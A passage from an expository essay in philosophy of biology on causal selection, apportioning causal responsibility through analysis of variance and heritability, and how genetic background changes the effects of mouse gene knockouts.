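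Baxter's main objection to Waters and Weber comes from technology. Both used altered tRNAs as their standard example of something biologists don't care about. But in 2000 Peter Schultz's laboratory reported an engineered tRNA that adds a nonstandard amino acid at a stop codon, where protein synthesis normally ends. Researchers have since used such tRNAs in living bacteria, yeast and mammalian cells. By placing a stop codon where they want it, they can insert the new amino acid at almost any point in a protein, and some of these amino acids help them follow how a protein changes shape.

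The difference between two engineered tRNAs explains why two proteins contain different artificial amino acids. The stop codon can't explain this, because the same codon sometimes ends the protein and sometimes doesn't. Baxter makes a similar case for green fluorescent protein, which biologists attach to other proteins to make them visible. Engineered variants of its gene produce different colours, which researchers rely on to work out when a cell is using a gene. Baxter concludes that biologists value fine-grained control over life processes, whether natural or artificial, and that the kind of control that matters varies between research programmes.

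This is a more serious problem for Weber than for Waters. Once a laboratory has cultures with different tRNAs, the tRNAs are actual difference-makers, so Waters' definitions still apply. The example does count against the further claim that biologists typically care only about relationships under actual conditions, since Schultz's group must have cared about this one before anyone had made it work. Weber has to exclude the engineered tRNAs even though the cells that contain them survive. Weber could reasonably answer that the proposal concerns explanations of how organisms stay alive, and that engineering has other aims, but this would confine the priority of genes to one part of biology.

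### Explaining a difference with something that doesn't vary

All these arguments are about picking causes. Ward (2023), in *Explaining Individual Differences*, instead asks what it takes to explain variation, and denies that the explanation must cite something that varies. Ward's example is a photograph, widely shared online in 2015, of a striped dress that some people saw as blue and black and others as white and gold. Part of the explanation is that people's visual systems differ in whether they treat the dress as being in shadow or in direct light, which is an actual difference-maker. But the photograph's unusual mix of blues and yellows matters too. When experimenters shifted the colours towards pink and green, the disagreement almost disappeared.

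Everyone who came across the photograph online saw the same mix of colours, so the mix wasn't an actual difference-maker among them. It was one among the participants in the experiment, because the experimenters varied it. Whether the mix is an actual difference-maker therefore depends on the population, as with gene A in the cage. Ward thinks the mix helps to explain the disagreement in both populations.

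On Ward's account, X is a cause of variation in Y in a population if some possible intervention on X would reduce the variance of Y, Var(Y), while the distribution of variables off the path from X to Y stays as it is. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean,

Var(Y) = Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² / n,

where n is the number of individuals. We can apply this to the hypothetical town of 1,000 people, in the case where everyone eats an ordinary diet and ten have PKU. Let Y be 1 for the ill and 0 for the well. The mean is 0.01 and the variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. Putting everyone on the special diet would reduce it to zero. On Waters' definition diet is only a potential difference-maker, since everyone eats the same way. On Ward's it is a cause of the variation in illness.

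Ward's account counts a great many things as causes, though. In a bottle of red-eyed and purple-eyed flies, disabling the white gene in every fly would make all the eyes white and bring the variance in eye colour to zero. So the working white gene, which all the flies have, counts as a cause of the difference between red and purple. Ward accepts that the test is liberal, but replies that some explanations answer more questions than others, that we can ignore changes that aren't serious possibilities, and that criteria such as specificity can pick out the most important causes. These seem like good replies, but the last one brings back the problem of causal selection. On Ward's account a uniform cause can explain a difference, but the account doesn't settle when that cause is worth mentioning.

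It also changes what a knockout might reveal about wild mice. If deleting gene A from all of them would shrink the differences in their size, then A is a cause of those differences on Ward's definition, even though no wild mouse lacks it. To show this, the experimenter would have to compare how much size varies within each group, rather than average sizes in the cage, with food and the other causes of size varying as they do in the wild.

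### Where the questions come from

The reply on Waters' behalf was that people choose the question and the facts determine the answer. The philosopher Lauren Ross has defended a similar division, in which scientists' aims determine which kind of causal control is valuable, and which causes offer it depends on the world. In *Causal selection in context*, a preprint posted in 2023 and revised in 2025, Margaret Farrell argues that the two parts aren't so separate, because scientists choose aims partly by looking at which causes they already know how to manipulate.

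PKU is one of Farrell's examples. The severity of the symptoms varies finely with how much phenylalanine a patient eats, but corresponds only loosely to which disabled alleles the patient has. Diet is therefore the more specific actual difference-maker for severity, yet the standard explanation of the disease starts with the gene. Environmental causes can be very specific in other species too. When experimenters raise the density of predators in small steps, wood frog tadpoles grow to correspondingly different sizes. Neither actual variation nor specificity explains why biologists look to genes so often.

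Farrell's explanation is partly historical. Genetic tools worked well on processes close to the DNA, and researchers then extended them to traits many steps away from it, such as body size. Farrell also draws on Helen Longino's finding that researchers on human behaviour mostly use work by others who share their approach. In many studies, choosing what to investigate already includes choosing a genetic cause.

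This doesn't make the answers subjective. A laboratory may choose to ask whether deleting gene A makes mice smaller, but the answer depends on the mice. Nor does Farrell claim that the focus on genes is unjustified. But anyone who surveys successful explanations to learn which causes matter most is working from a sample biased by the available tools. A collection of knockout studies that all kept food and temperature constant can't show how often food or temperature would have made as much difference to the same traits.

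## Corn height and Jane's height: Sober on how much difference a cause makes

Waters' definitions let a biologist work out which causes account for the differences in a population. People often also want to know how much each cause contributes, such as how much of a child's height comes from genes and how much from food. In *Apportioning causal responsibility*, which dates from 1988, Sober (2010) compares the question of whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity with the question of whether Jane's height is due more to her genes or to her environment.

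A physicist can say how much gravity and electricity each contribute to a particle's acceleration. Newton's law of gravity gives the force from nearby masses, and Coulomb's law gives the force from electric charges. The physicist can calculate each force separately, then add them. Suppose both act in the same direction, and gravity alone would give an acceleration of 3 units and electricity alone 2. The particle then accelerates at 5 units, and gravity contributed 3 of them.

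Sober distinguishes how much a cause contributed from how much difference it made. The difference gravity made is the actual acceleration, 5, minus the acceleration there would have been without gravity, 2, which is 3. Gravity's contribution is also 3, because each force acts in the same way whether or not the other is present.

Nothing like this works for Jane's height. No law gives the height her genes would produce in no environment at all. If she is 170 cm tall, removing either all her genes or her whole environment would reduce her height by 170 cm. Each therefore makes a difference of 170 cm, but these differences add up to 340 cm, so they can't be shares of her height.

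Sober imagines a world in which the question about contributions would make sense for Jane too. People there grow by accumulating height particles, some from their genes and some from their surroundings, and a person's height depends only on how many they have. We could find out how much of Jane's height came from her genes by counting the particles that came from them. The geneticist Lewontin makes the same point about building a wall in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, a reprint of a 1974 article). If two men both lay bricks, we can count how many each laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't work out who did more by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks.

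### Variance in a cornfield

Biologists usually respond by asking about differences between individuals, using a statistical method called analysis of variance. In its standard two-way form, a researcher grows several genotypes in several environments and splits the average height in each combination into four parts:

xᵢⱼ = μ + gᵢ + eⱼ + (ge)ᵢⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is the average height of genotype i in environment j, and μ is the grand mean, the average over the whole table. The row effect gᵢ is genotype i's average minus μ, and the column effect eⱼ is environment j's average minus μ. The interaction (ge)ᵢⱼ is what remains of xᵢⱼ after subtracting μ, gᵢ and eⱼ.

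Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, gives an invented example with three strains of corn and three fertilisers, with heights in centimetres.

| Strain | SuperGro | FastGro | Green | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive | 145 | 115 | 85 | 115 |
| Normal | 140 | 110 | 80 | 110 |
| Cheap | 135 | 105 | 75 | 105 |
| Average | 140 | 110 | 80 | 110 |

For the Expensive strain with SuperGro, the formula gives 110 + 5 + 30 + 0 = 145. The interaction is zero in every cell, because switching strains changes the height by the same amount whatever the fertiliser.

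Each factor's contribution to the variation is the sum of its squared effects, with each effect counted three times because it applies to three cells. The sum is 3 × (5² + 0² + 5²) = 150 for the strains and 3 × (30² + 0² + 30²) = 5,400 for the fertilisers, so fertiliser accounts for about 97 per cent of the variation in the table.

That figure depends on what the farmer planted. A farmer who grows only the Normal strain, with all three fertilisers, gets heights of 140, 110 and 80 cm, and fertiliser accounts for all the variation. A farmer who grows all three strains with FastGro gets 115, 110 and 105 cm, and strain accounts for all of it. Strain can also account for most of the variation when both factors vary, as when a farmer grows the same three strains with three nearly identical fertilisers, whose effects are +1, 0 and −1 cm. The sum of squares is then 3 × (1 + 0 + 1) = 6 for the fertilisers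 and 150 for the strains, so strain accounts for about 96 per cent.

A Normal plant that gets FastGro is 110 cm tall in all of these fields except perhaps the last, where the farmer may have chosen other fertilisers. Its genes and the soil around its roots work the same way whatever is growing in the next row. The percentages therefore describe the field and should not be applied to the individual plant.

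### Jane in two populations

Sober's argument about Jane illustrates this with a table of three genotypes and three environments. Jane has genotype G2, grew up in environment E2 and is 170 cm tall. The argument depends on five of the nine cells. The two marked with an asterisk are additions that keep the interaction at zero, and the remaining two don't affect the argument.

| | E1 | E2 | E3 |
|---|---|---|---|
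| G1 | 160* | 170 | – |
| G2 | 160 | 170 (Jane) | 170 |
| G3 | – | 155 | 155* |

Suppose Jane is 170 cm tall, has genotype G2 and grew up in environment E2. In her town, people have genotypes G1 and G2 and environments E1 and E2 in equal numbers, and the average height is 165 cm. Jane would still be 170 cm tall if she had G1, but she would be 160 cm tall if she had grown up in E1. Relative to the average, E1 has an effect of −5 cm and E2 has an effect of +5 cm. The genotypes have no effect, so environment accounts for all the variation in height.

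Suppose instead that Jane's town has genotypes G2 and G3 and environments E2 and E3. She would still be 170 cm tall if she had been raised in E3, but only 155 cm tall if she had G3. The average height is 162.5 cm. G2 has an effect of +7.5 cm, G3 has an effect of −7.5 cm, and the environments have no effect, so genes account for all the variation in height.

Jane's genes, upbringing and height are the same in both towns. In the first, her genes make no difference to her height, and in the second, her environment makes none. Sober describes this as a failure of locality. A question about an individual is local if the answer depends only on that individual and the processes that affected it. The question of how much gravity contributed to a particle's acceleration is local, because other particles are irrelevant unless they exert a force on it. The question of how much difference Jane's genes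 made to her height is not local if the answer depends on who else lives in town.

Northcott replies that the comparison is still about Jane herself. With G3 in E2 she would have been 155 cm tall, even if nobody in town had G3. Other people with G3 are just evidence of what would have happened to her. This seems right, but it doesn't remove the dependence that Sober found. Jane would have been 170 cm tall with G1 and 155 cm with G3, so "the difference her genes made" is incomplete without a specified alternative. In Sober's two towns, her neighbours' genes determine that alternative.

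### Lewontin on removing a source of variance

Lewontin's main objection to analysis of variance is that it describes only one population at one time, but researchers often use it to answer questions about causes. All the terms in the formula are in units of height, so the analysis can't show whether a small environmental effect means that the environments hardly differed or that they differed greatly and the plants were insensitive to them. It also can't show whether the genetic variance in a trait is small because no available allele affects the trait much or because every individual has the same allele of a very important gene, as the wild mice in the previous section do with gene A.

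According to Lewontin, a researcher needs the norm of reaction of each genotype, a table or graph of the trait that genotype produces in each environment. The corn table gives three norms of reaction, one in each row. They are parallel, which makes analysis of variance look more informative than it usually is.

When norms of reaction aren't parallel, the environment can change the height of every genotype and still have no main effect. Suppose a crop has two equally common genotypes. In mild fields both grow to 20 cm. In hot fields, one grows to 10 cm and the other to 30 cm. Nine-tenths of the plants of each genotype are in mild fields and one-tenth in hot ones. The average height is 20 cm in both kinds of field, so the environment's main effect is zero. The total variance is 0.1 × 10² = 10, of which analysis of variance attributes 1 to genotype and 9 to interaction.

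Making the environment uniform can lower or raise the variance, depending on which environment the farmer picks. If the farmer moves every plant to a mild field, the variance falls to zero. If the farmer moves them all to hot fields, half the plants grow to 10 cm and half to 30 cm, and the variance rises from 10 to 100. Lewontin uses examples of this kind against the psychologist Arthur Jensen, who had described the genetic variance as the variation that would be left if the environment were constant.

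Finding little interaction in the data does not show that the effects are additive in general because, as Lewontin points out, a population in a narrow range of environments will often show much less interaction than there is over the full range. Someone who sampled only the mild fields would find no interaction, and no effect of genotype either.

Lewontin had little evidence about how often norms of reaction cross, because a researcher has to raise the same genotype in several environments to find out, which is impossible for complex human traits. He plotted data that Dobzhansky and Spassky published in 1944 on how well larvae of one fruit fly species survived at 16.5, 21 and 25.5°C. A few genotypes did badly at every temperature. Most did better at some temperatures than at others, and their lines crossed repeatedly.

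Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, accepts that there is a problem but objects that Lewontin's examples do not clearly distinguish effects from measurable factors. A field trial may show that corn grows 30 cm taller in one location without showing whether nitrogen, drainage or something else is responsible. Anyone who draws a graph with temperature on one axis assumes that the relevant factor has already been found.

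### Northcott's alternative

Lewontin concluded that geneticists should "stop the endless search for better methods of estimating useless quantities". Northcott thinks the strength of a cause is a useful quantity, but that variance is the wrong way to measure it. Northcott's measure is again the interventionist subtraction, which compares the actual level of the cause with a comparison level, C₀.

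For an Expensive plant with SuperGro, the environment makes a difference of 145 cm compared with an environment in which nothing grows, and the genes make the same difference compared with having no genes. Against the average of the other two fertilisers, SuperGro makes a difference of 145 − 100 = 45 cm. Against the average of the other two strains, the Expensive strain makes a difference of 145 − 137.5 = 7.5 cm. Northcott concludes that the claim that genes and environment are equally necessary is compatible with the claim that environment matters more in this field, because the two claims use the same formula with different values of C₀.

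A farmer deciding what to buy needs to compare the effects of the available options. In the original field, each of the three strains and each of the three fertilisers is used on a third of the plants, and the average height is 110 cm. Suppose the farmer can afford only one of two changes. Planting only the Expensive strain would raise the average to 115 cm, while putting SuperGro on 40 per cent of the plants and each of the other fertilisers on 30 per cent would raise it to 113 cm. The farmer should change the strain, even though fertiliser accounts for 97 per cent of the variation in height. With a different pair of options, fertiliser could be the better buy.

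Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, adds that researchers often want to know the level of an effect, not how much it varies. One textbook example of analysis of variance concerns how the breed and age of cows affect the percentage of butterfat, but a dairy farmer would presumably like more butterfat whether or not the cows all produce the same amount. In the corn example, giving every plant SuperGro raises the average height from 110 to 140 cm, but the share of variance due to fertiliser falls to zero.

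These objections work well against anyone who uses shares of variance to rank causes. They work less well against the method as a whole, because the analysis also gives the row and column averages, which show a farmer that SuperGro adds 30 cm compared with FastGro. Northcott's greenhouse example has a similar weakness. The table shows a farmer's yield per plant.

| | Old greenhouse | New greenhouse | Average |
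|---|---|---|---|
| Old strain | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| New strain | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Suppose a farmer has the old strain in the old greenhouse and can afford to replace only one of them. The new strain would raise the yield by 4 and the new greenhouse by 2, so the farmer should buy the strain. But the two strains have the same average yield across the greenhouses, while the two greenhouses have different average yields across the strains, so an analysis of variance gives 0 for strain and 4 for greenhouse. Northcott argues that anyone who relied on it would have to upgrade the greenhouse.

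But the averages show that the new greenhouse lowers the yield, which counts against buying it. The analysis would also attribute 16 of the total of 20 to the interaction, which should warn a careful reader not to rely on averages at all. Still, the example shows that a decision about one farm needs only three of the four cells, and that including the fourth can hide the answer. Northcott takes Sober to have proposed applying the method to individuals in this way, but admits that a referee disagreed and that the relevant passages aren't entirely clear.

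### What a share of variance is good for

Defenders of the method generally accept that it describes one population. Lu and Bourrat (2022), in *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective*, argue that this description can still be causal. Heritability is the share of the variance in a trait that is due to genetic differences, and they interpret it as how much the variance would fall if an intervention removed those differences. They also connect heritability with Waters, because it concerns the differences that a population actually contains.

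Their example has two genotypes in three environments. The first genotype grows to 5, 10 and 15 units and the second to 15, 20 and 25. The total variance is 41.7 and the genetic variance is 25, so the heritability is 0.6. If every plant had the same genotype, the variance would fall by 60 per cent to 16.7, whichever genotype it was.

In a second example, Lu and Bourrat change the second genotype's heights to 27, 20 and 13, so that the two genotypes respond to the environment in opposite directions. The total variance is now 49.7 and the heritability is 0.503. Giving every plant the first genotype would cut the variance by about 66 per cent, and giving every plant the second would cut it by about 34 per cent. The heritability is the average of these two reductions and matches neither. Lu and Bourrat accept that the usual estimate is misleading in such cases. They recommend working out the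 effect of each intervention from a causal model, which requires the kind of knowledge Lewontin was asking for.

The formula also omits a term that is needed when genes and environments do not vary independently. For example, plants that grow large may also spread their roots into richer soil. The total variance then includes the covariance, which measures how far the genetic and environmental effects go together. Lynch and Bourrat (2017), in *Interpreting Heritability Causally*, propose to count this term as genetic if the individual's own genotype leads to the environment, and as environmental otherwise. If some children had an allele that made them like the smell of books, and they read more as a result, the resulting differences in test scores would count as genetic. If children grew up among books because of their parents' genes, the covariance would count as environmental. This rule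 makes the accounting consistent, but it makes the figure less useful to a teacher, who could change how many books each child has.

Variance shares also have a practical defence. *Sacerdote Replies*, an economist's blog post, considers a cost-benefit analysis that assumes family environment explains 50 per cent of the variance in some outcome. Improving the environment by one standard deviation would improve the outcome by about 0.7 standard deviations. If the true share is 10 per cent, the gain is only about 0.3. These figures are the square roots of the shares, and they hold if the effects are additive and independent.

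That is useful to someone planning to move a family from one ordinary environment to a better one, but it is much less informative about environments outside the present range. In the hypothetical town where everyone ate an ordinary diet, the environment's share of the variance in PKU was zero, yet a special diet would have prevented nearly all the harm.

Plant and animal breeders are better justified in using heritability, because they want a prediction about the population they have. They use a narrower heritability, h², which counts only the additive effects of alleles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* gives their equation as h² = R/S, where S is how far the chosen parents exceed the population average and R is how far their offspring do. If h² is 0.4 and a breeder picks parents that are 10 cm taller than average, the offspring should be about 4 cm taller than average.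 Lewontin accepted such predictions as a legitimate use of the method, though he doubted that they mattered much for humans.

### A force that replaces gravity

In the particle example, gravity's contribution equaled the difference it made. Sober makes the two differ by adding a switch that turns on a third force if gravity is absent. Suppose this force would also give the particle an acceleration of 3 units.

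| | Gravity | Electricity | Third force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happens | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Gravity absent, switch working | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Gravity absent, switch disabled | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Gravity still contributes 3 units, because the particle, the masses around it and the law of gravity are all as before. But removing gravity makes no difference to the acceleration if the switch is working, and a difference of 3 if someone disables the switch first. So how much difference gravity made depends on whether we let the backup act in the imagined case without gravity.

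Sober illustrates the same point with an example in which Sherlock Holmes shoots Moriarty while Watson stands ready to fire if Holmes doesn't. Holmes's shot kills Moriarty, who would have died anyway. On Northcott's account, the shot makes all the difference compared with neither man shooting, but none compared with Watson shooting instead. Northcott thinks it is more natural to hold Watson's inaction fixed, but notes that on the philosopher David Lewis's approach, the nearest alternative to Holmes shooting would normally be one in which Watson shoots.

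The right choice depends on the purpose. Leaving the switch working shows whether removing gravity would slow the particle, while disabling the switch, or measuring the force directly, shows what gravity is doing now. Deleting a gene whose loss the organism compensates for is like removing gravity with the switch working.

Sober concludes that "causes may make no difference, but they are causes nonetheless". Jane's genes likewise helped to make her 170 cm tall, even in the town where swapping them for a neighbour's would have changed nothing. Northcott thinks the apparent paradox comes from mixing two comparisons, one with having no genes and one with having the neighbour's genes. That explains Jane's case, but in the physics case gravity's 3 units can also be calculated from the masses, without removing anything. Geneticists have no equivalent law for the height that a gene contributes,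 so they have to rely on comparisons and decide each time whether to leave the backups working.

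## Mouse knockouts across inbred strains

Most researchers who disable a mouse gene do it in a single inbred strain. Breeders make an inbred strain by mating brothers with sisters for at least 20 generations, until the animals are nearly identical genetically and carry the same allele on both copies of nearly every gene. The most widely used strain is C57BL/6, or B6. Claims about what a gene does in mice are therefore often based on what happened when B6 mice lost it.

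### Making a knockout mouse

The classic method starts with embryonic stem cells, usually from the 129 strain. Researchers build a piece of DNA that matches the target gene at both ends but has a drug-resistance gene in the middle. In a few cells, the DNA repair machinery replaces the matching stretch of chromosome with this piece, which breaks the target gene. The drug kills most of the cells that did not take up the piece, and a DNA test identifies the survivors in which it landed in the right place.

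The researcher injects these cells into early embryos, usually from B6, and a foster mother carries the embryos to term. The pups are chimeras, with some tissue from each strain. If some of a chimera's sperm come from the 129 cells, mating it with B6 females gives pups that have one disabled copy of the gene. When these carriers mate with each other, on average a quarter of their pups have two disabled copies, half have one and a quarter have none.

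Each pup from this last cross has a different mixture of 129 and B6 DNA. Pure B6 mice would be a poor control for the knockouts because the two groups differ at thousands of genes. Littermates with two working copies are a better control. They shared a womb and a nest with the knockouts, and, as in the fly broods, differences in genes on other chromosomes tend to even out between the two groups.

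*Mutant mice and neuroscience* (1997) noted that commonly used stem cell lines did not come from fully inbred strains. It recommended that researchers describe the genetic background of their mice exactly and keep it simple enough for others to recreate.

### Flanking genes

Robert Gerlai pointed out in 1996 that using littermates as controls does not remove strain differences in genes close to the target. The disabled copy sits on a chromosome from strain 129, and offspring tend to inherit neighbouring genes together, as the flies did with the genes around purple.

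Suppose a gene N lies so close to the target that recombination separates the two in only 1 per cent of eggs and sperm. A knockout then has the 129 version of N on both chromosomes with probability 0.99², or about 98 per cent, and a littermate with two working copies of the target has the B6 version on both with the same probability. If the 129 version of N makes mice more anxious than the B6 version does, the knockouts will be more anxious than these littermates even if the target gene does not affect anxiety.

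The usual remedy is backcrossing, in which a breeder mates the carriers with B6 mice, keeps the pups that inherit the disabled copy, and repeats the cross for many generations. If recombination separates a gene from the target with probability r in each generation, the chance that the gene's 129 version remains after ten generations is (1 − r)¹⁰.

| Chance of separation in each generation | Chance that the 129 version remains after ten |
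|---|---|
| 50 per cent (a gene on another chromosome) | 0.1 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 35 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 90 per cent |

Ten generations of backcrossing remove nearly all the 129 DNA from other chromosomes but very little from the region around the target gene, which may contain a dozen or more genes. *Fischer-344 Tp53-knockout rats exhibit a high rate of bone and brain neoplasia* makes the same point about genetically modified rats, in which breeding can fix closely linked DNA whose effects go unnoticed.

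Researchers can check for this by comparing normal mice with 129 DNA in that region to normal mice with B6 DNA there, or by giving the knockouts a working copy of the gene to see if the effect disappears. They can also avoid most of the problem by disabling the gene directly in the strain they want to study, which newer gene-editing methods make much easier.

The review *Rodent strain differences in sensory function and gating* distinguishes the effects of flanking genes from interactions between a mutation and its genetic background. If flanking genes caused the difference, the claim that losing the target gene caused it is false. If the mutation interacts with its background, the claim is true for that background but may be false for another, and a better control group will not make it general.

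### Lethal at different ages

In 1995, David Threadgill and colleagues reported an early example of a knockout's effects depending on genetic background. They disabled the mouse gene for the EGF receptor, a protein through which cells receive a signal to grow. Embryos without the receptor died around the time of implantation on the CF-1 background, and in mid-pregnancy, with placental defects, on the 129 background. On the CD-1 background, some lived for up to three weeks after birth and had abnormalities in the skin, kidneys, brain, liver and gut.

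All three groups needed the receptor, but a researcher who had only CF-1 mice could not have learned what it does in the skin or kidneys, because every mutant died before these organs developed.

With other genes, whether the mutants survive depends on the strain, as it does in yeast. Mutations in the human version of Hnf1a cause an inherited form of diabetes. In *A suppressor locus for MODY3-diabetes*, researchers bred the same disabled allele of the mouse gene into several strains. On a 129 background, mutants had normal blood sugar in the first week and started to develop diabetes after weaning. On B6, more than 95 per cent of the mutants died within a day of birth. Whether a laboratory called Hnf1a a diabetes gene or an essential gene would therefore depend on which of these strains it used.

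### Two genes in 30 strains

These cases could be unusual. Sittig, Carbonetto and colleagues (2016) tested this more systematically in *Genetic background limits generalizability of genotype-phenotype relationships*, using two genes, Cacna1c and Tcf7l2. Large studies of human DNA had linked both genes to psychiatric disorders, and Tcf7l2 more strongly to type 2 diabetes. Earlier work in single strains had found that mice with one working copy of Tcf7l2 differed from normal mice in fear learning and anxiety. Mice with one working copy of Cacna1c had seemed less anxious, and the females less prone to behaviour that researchers treat as a sign of depression.

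The team mated B6 males carrying one null (completely disabled) allele with normal females from 30 inbred strains. About half of each litter inherited the null allele. An inbred mother gives all her pups the same DNA, and so does a B6 father, apart from the null allele and the DNA flanking it. Within each cross, carriers and their littermates were therefore nearly identical except at the target. This comparison is much cleaner than one using mixed litters descended from a chimera. The mother's half of the genome differed between crosses.

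Sittig and Palmer (2017), in *Palmer4*, the public record of the Cacna1c data, list body weight and four behavioural tests:

- a five-minute test in a box with a lit side and a dark side, where anxious mice spend more time in the dark;
- 30 minutes in an open arena, to measure movement, exploration, anxiety and the response to methamphetamine;
- a six-minute swim, in which the experimenters timed how long the mouse stayed immobile;
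- a test of how strongly the mouse startled at a loud noise.

Under the protocol in the Mouse Phenome Database, each mouse had an arbitrary number, so experimenters could not tell its strain or genotype from the label. The mice rested for at least four days after each of the first three behavioural tests. For Tcf7l2, the team also measured fear learning and blood sugar.

Some effects were consistent across the panel. Losing one copy of Cacna1c affected how much mice avoided the light and how they startled, while losing one copy of Tcf7l2 lowered body weight and reduced the fear mice showed in a place where they had received a shock. But the team also told BioWorld (*Single mouse strain research strains credibility, study shows*) that it had found "extremely strong interactions with genetic background". Many effects were much larger in some strains than in others, and four reversed direction.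 For example, mice with one copy of Tcf7l2 startled less at a loud noise than their littermates in some strains and more in others. Abraham Palmer, the senior author, said background mattered much more than sex.

Two laboratories using different strains could therefore have published opposite conclusions about Tcf7l2's effect on the startle response, and each would have been correct about its own mice.

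The estimates for individual strains are imprecise, though. According to the Mouse Phenome Database, most strains in the Cacna1c study had only four to eight normal mice of each sex. With six carriers and six controls, the estimated difference has a standard error of √(1/6 + 1/6) = 0.58 standard deviations. If the mutation did nothing in any strain, about half of the 30 estimates would still be positive and half negative, and one or two would probably look significant. So finding both positive and negative estimates isn't enough to show that the effect reverses between strains.

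The statistical test for interaction, as in the analysis of variance of corn height, gives better evidence. It uses all the mice at once to compare the scatter in the mutation's effect across strains with the scatter that chance would produce. It provides good evidence that the effect differs between strains, but much weaker evidence about the effect in any particular strain.

The panel may also understate the differences. NeuWrite West's *The Best-Laid Schemes of Mice and Men* points out that every mouse in the study was half B6, so pure strains might have varied more.

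### Three answers about Chd8

Tabbaa, Knoll and Levitt (2023) used a similar design for a gene linked to autism in *Mouse population genetics phenocopies heterogeneity of human Chd8 haploinsufficiency*. People with one disabled copy of CHD8 often have autism, an enlarged head, intellectual disability or anxiety, but the combination and severity vary from person to person. The researchers mated B6 females with one disabled copy to males from 33 strains, including B6 itself, and measured 14 traits in 1,041 offspring. They tested about eight carriers and eight normal mice of each sex per paternal strain.

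A study like this gives at least three answers to what the gene does. The first is the effect in a single strain, which is the average for its carriers minus the average for their normal littermates. The second is the average of these effects over the panel, and the third is how widely they vary around that average. The table gives all three for Chd8, with effect sizes in standard deviations and the direction of change in words.

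| Trait | B6 alone | Average over the panel | Spread over the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain weight | no significant change | heavier (0.7) | significantly heavier in 67 per cent of strains for males, 42 per cent for females |
| Anxiety in a bright arena | females less anxious (1.1), males not significantly changed | more anxious (0.3) | significantly more anxious in 18 per cent of strains for males, 9 per cent for females |
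| Activity in a dark arena | less active (1.6 for females, 0.9 for males) | less active (0.7) | significantly less active in 52 per cent of strains for males, 61 per cent for females |

Someone who studied only B6 mice would conclude that losing a copy of Chd8 has no detectable effect on brain weight and makes females calmer. The average over the panel suggests that it does affect brain weight, which matches what doctors see in people, and that it makes females less calm. B6 and the average agree on activity.

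In fear learning, carriers and normal mice did not differ significantly over the whole panel, and the effects were only about 0.1. But male carriers from strain CC10 learned to fear a tone more strongly than their littermates did, and male carriers from strain CC28 learned to fear it less strongly. The claim that Chd8 does not affect fear learning is therefore a fair description of the average but may be wrong about both of these strains.

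The B6 results need the same caution as Sittig's strains. If a mutation changes a trait by 0.7 standard deviations, a test with eight mice in each group will miss it about three times in four, so the blank for brain weight in B6 may hide a real effect that the test missed. Tabbaa and colleagues make the same point about some of their strains. For the same reason, the percentages in the last column are not the percentages of strains in which the mutation has an effect. Of the 66 combinations of strain and sex, only B6 females had carriers that were significantly less anxious. If the mutation had no effect on anxiety in any strain, chance would produce one or two such results, so the reversal in B6 females could well be due to chance.

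The average has its own problem, because it depends on which strains are in the panel. Tabbaa and colleagues chose five of their strains partly because they are unusually sociable, which made differences in social behaviour easier to see. A different panel could have given a different average, just as a different mixture of neighbours changed how much difference Jane's genes made.

Some effects are strong enough that the choice of strain doesn't matter much. When a carrier and a normal mouse met head-on in a narrow tube, the carrier usually made the other back out. The average effect was above 2 standard deviations, and it was significant in about two-thirds of the 21 strains tested. But among CC12 males, normal mice dominated the carriers they lived with.

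### A behaviour that laboratory mice have lost

A knockout can't reduce a behaviour that normal mice of the strain never perform. Pat Levitt, the senior researcher on the Chd8 study, told The Transmitter (*CHD8 mutation in 33 mouse strains yields range of traits*) that B6 mice are among the least social, so "you're already in the basement" if you want to disrupt their sociability. Geneticists would have the same problem if they looked for the purple gene's effect on eye colour in white-eyed flies.

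The gene Trpc2 is a clearer example. It encodes an ion channel in the organ mice use to detect pheromones, the chemical signals between animals. In *Mapping ecologically relevant social behaviours by gene knockout in wild mice*, Chalfin, Dayan and colleagues (2014) crossed laboratory mice lacking Trpc2 with wild mice. According to Science News' *Taking lab mice back to their roots*, the wild mice came from fields in Idaho and the crossing went on for ten generations. Normal females on this wild background attacked other females and pups, which females of laboratory strains almost never do. Females without Trpc2 attacked much less.

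Nobody could have found this role in the usual strains, because breeders had spent decades removing aggressive animals and the behaviour had nearly disappeared. But laboratory mothers without Trpc2 are already worse at defending their pups, as Hasen and Gammie (2010) note in *Trpc2-deficient lactating mice exhibit altered brain and behavioral responses to bedding stimuli*, so Science News goes too far in saying that the gene appears to have no function at all in laboratory mice. Moving the mutation to a wild background revealed more of what the gene does, particularly in females that aren't protecting a litter.

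The wild-background knockouts would also have kept laboratory DNA near Trpc2, for the reason Gerlai gave. That DNA seems unlikely to explain the result, since a gene for detecting pheromones is an obvious candidate for causing a change in social behaviour, but backcrossing alone doesn't rule it out.

### The laboratory as part of the background

John Crabbe, Douglas Wahlsten and Bruce Dudek showed in 1999 that mice of the same strain can behave differently in different laboratories. They tested several inbred strains and a knockout line in Portland, Albany and Edmonton, using the same equipment and protocols and mice of the same age. The six behavioural tests included an open arena, a maze with exposed arms and a choice between water and alcohol.

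Results differed between strains in every test, but they also differed between laboratories. For some tests, the size of the difference between strains depended on the laboratory, although the laboratories agreed closely on which strains preferred alcohol. Crabbe's group concluded that a laboratory's findings about a mutant may be peculiar to that laboratory. They could not identify the cause, but the people who handled the mice are one possibility.

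Testing many strains in one building doesn't address this problem. Sittig's mice all came from the same vendor and lived together, so differences in gut bacteria are unlikely to explain the differences between strains. But this also means that all 30 effects come from one environment.

Parental care makes it even harder to separate the effects of genes and environment. The mothers in Sittig's study came from 30 strains, so any differences in how they raised their pups were counted as effects of genetic background. Tabbaa and colleagues avoided this by using only B6 mothers and removing the fathers before birth. Yet a follow-up, *Offspring genetic diversity regulates rearing experiences that predict differential susceptibility to Chd8*, links the pups' own genes to how they are reared, and their rearing to how much the mutation affects them. Some of the variation in the original Chd8 study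 may therefore come from how genetically identical mothers treated different pups.

### Is one standard strain enough?

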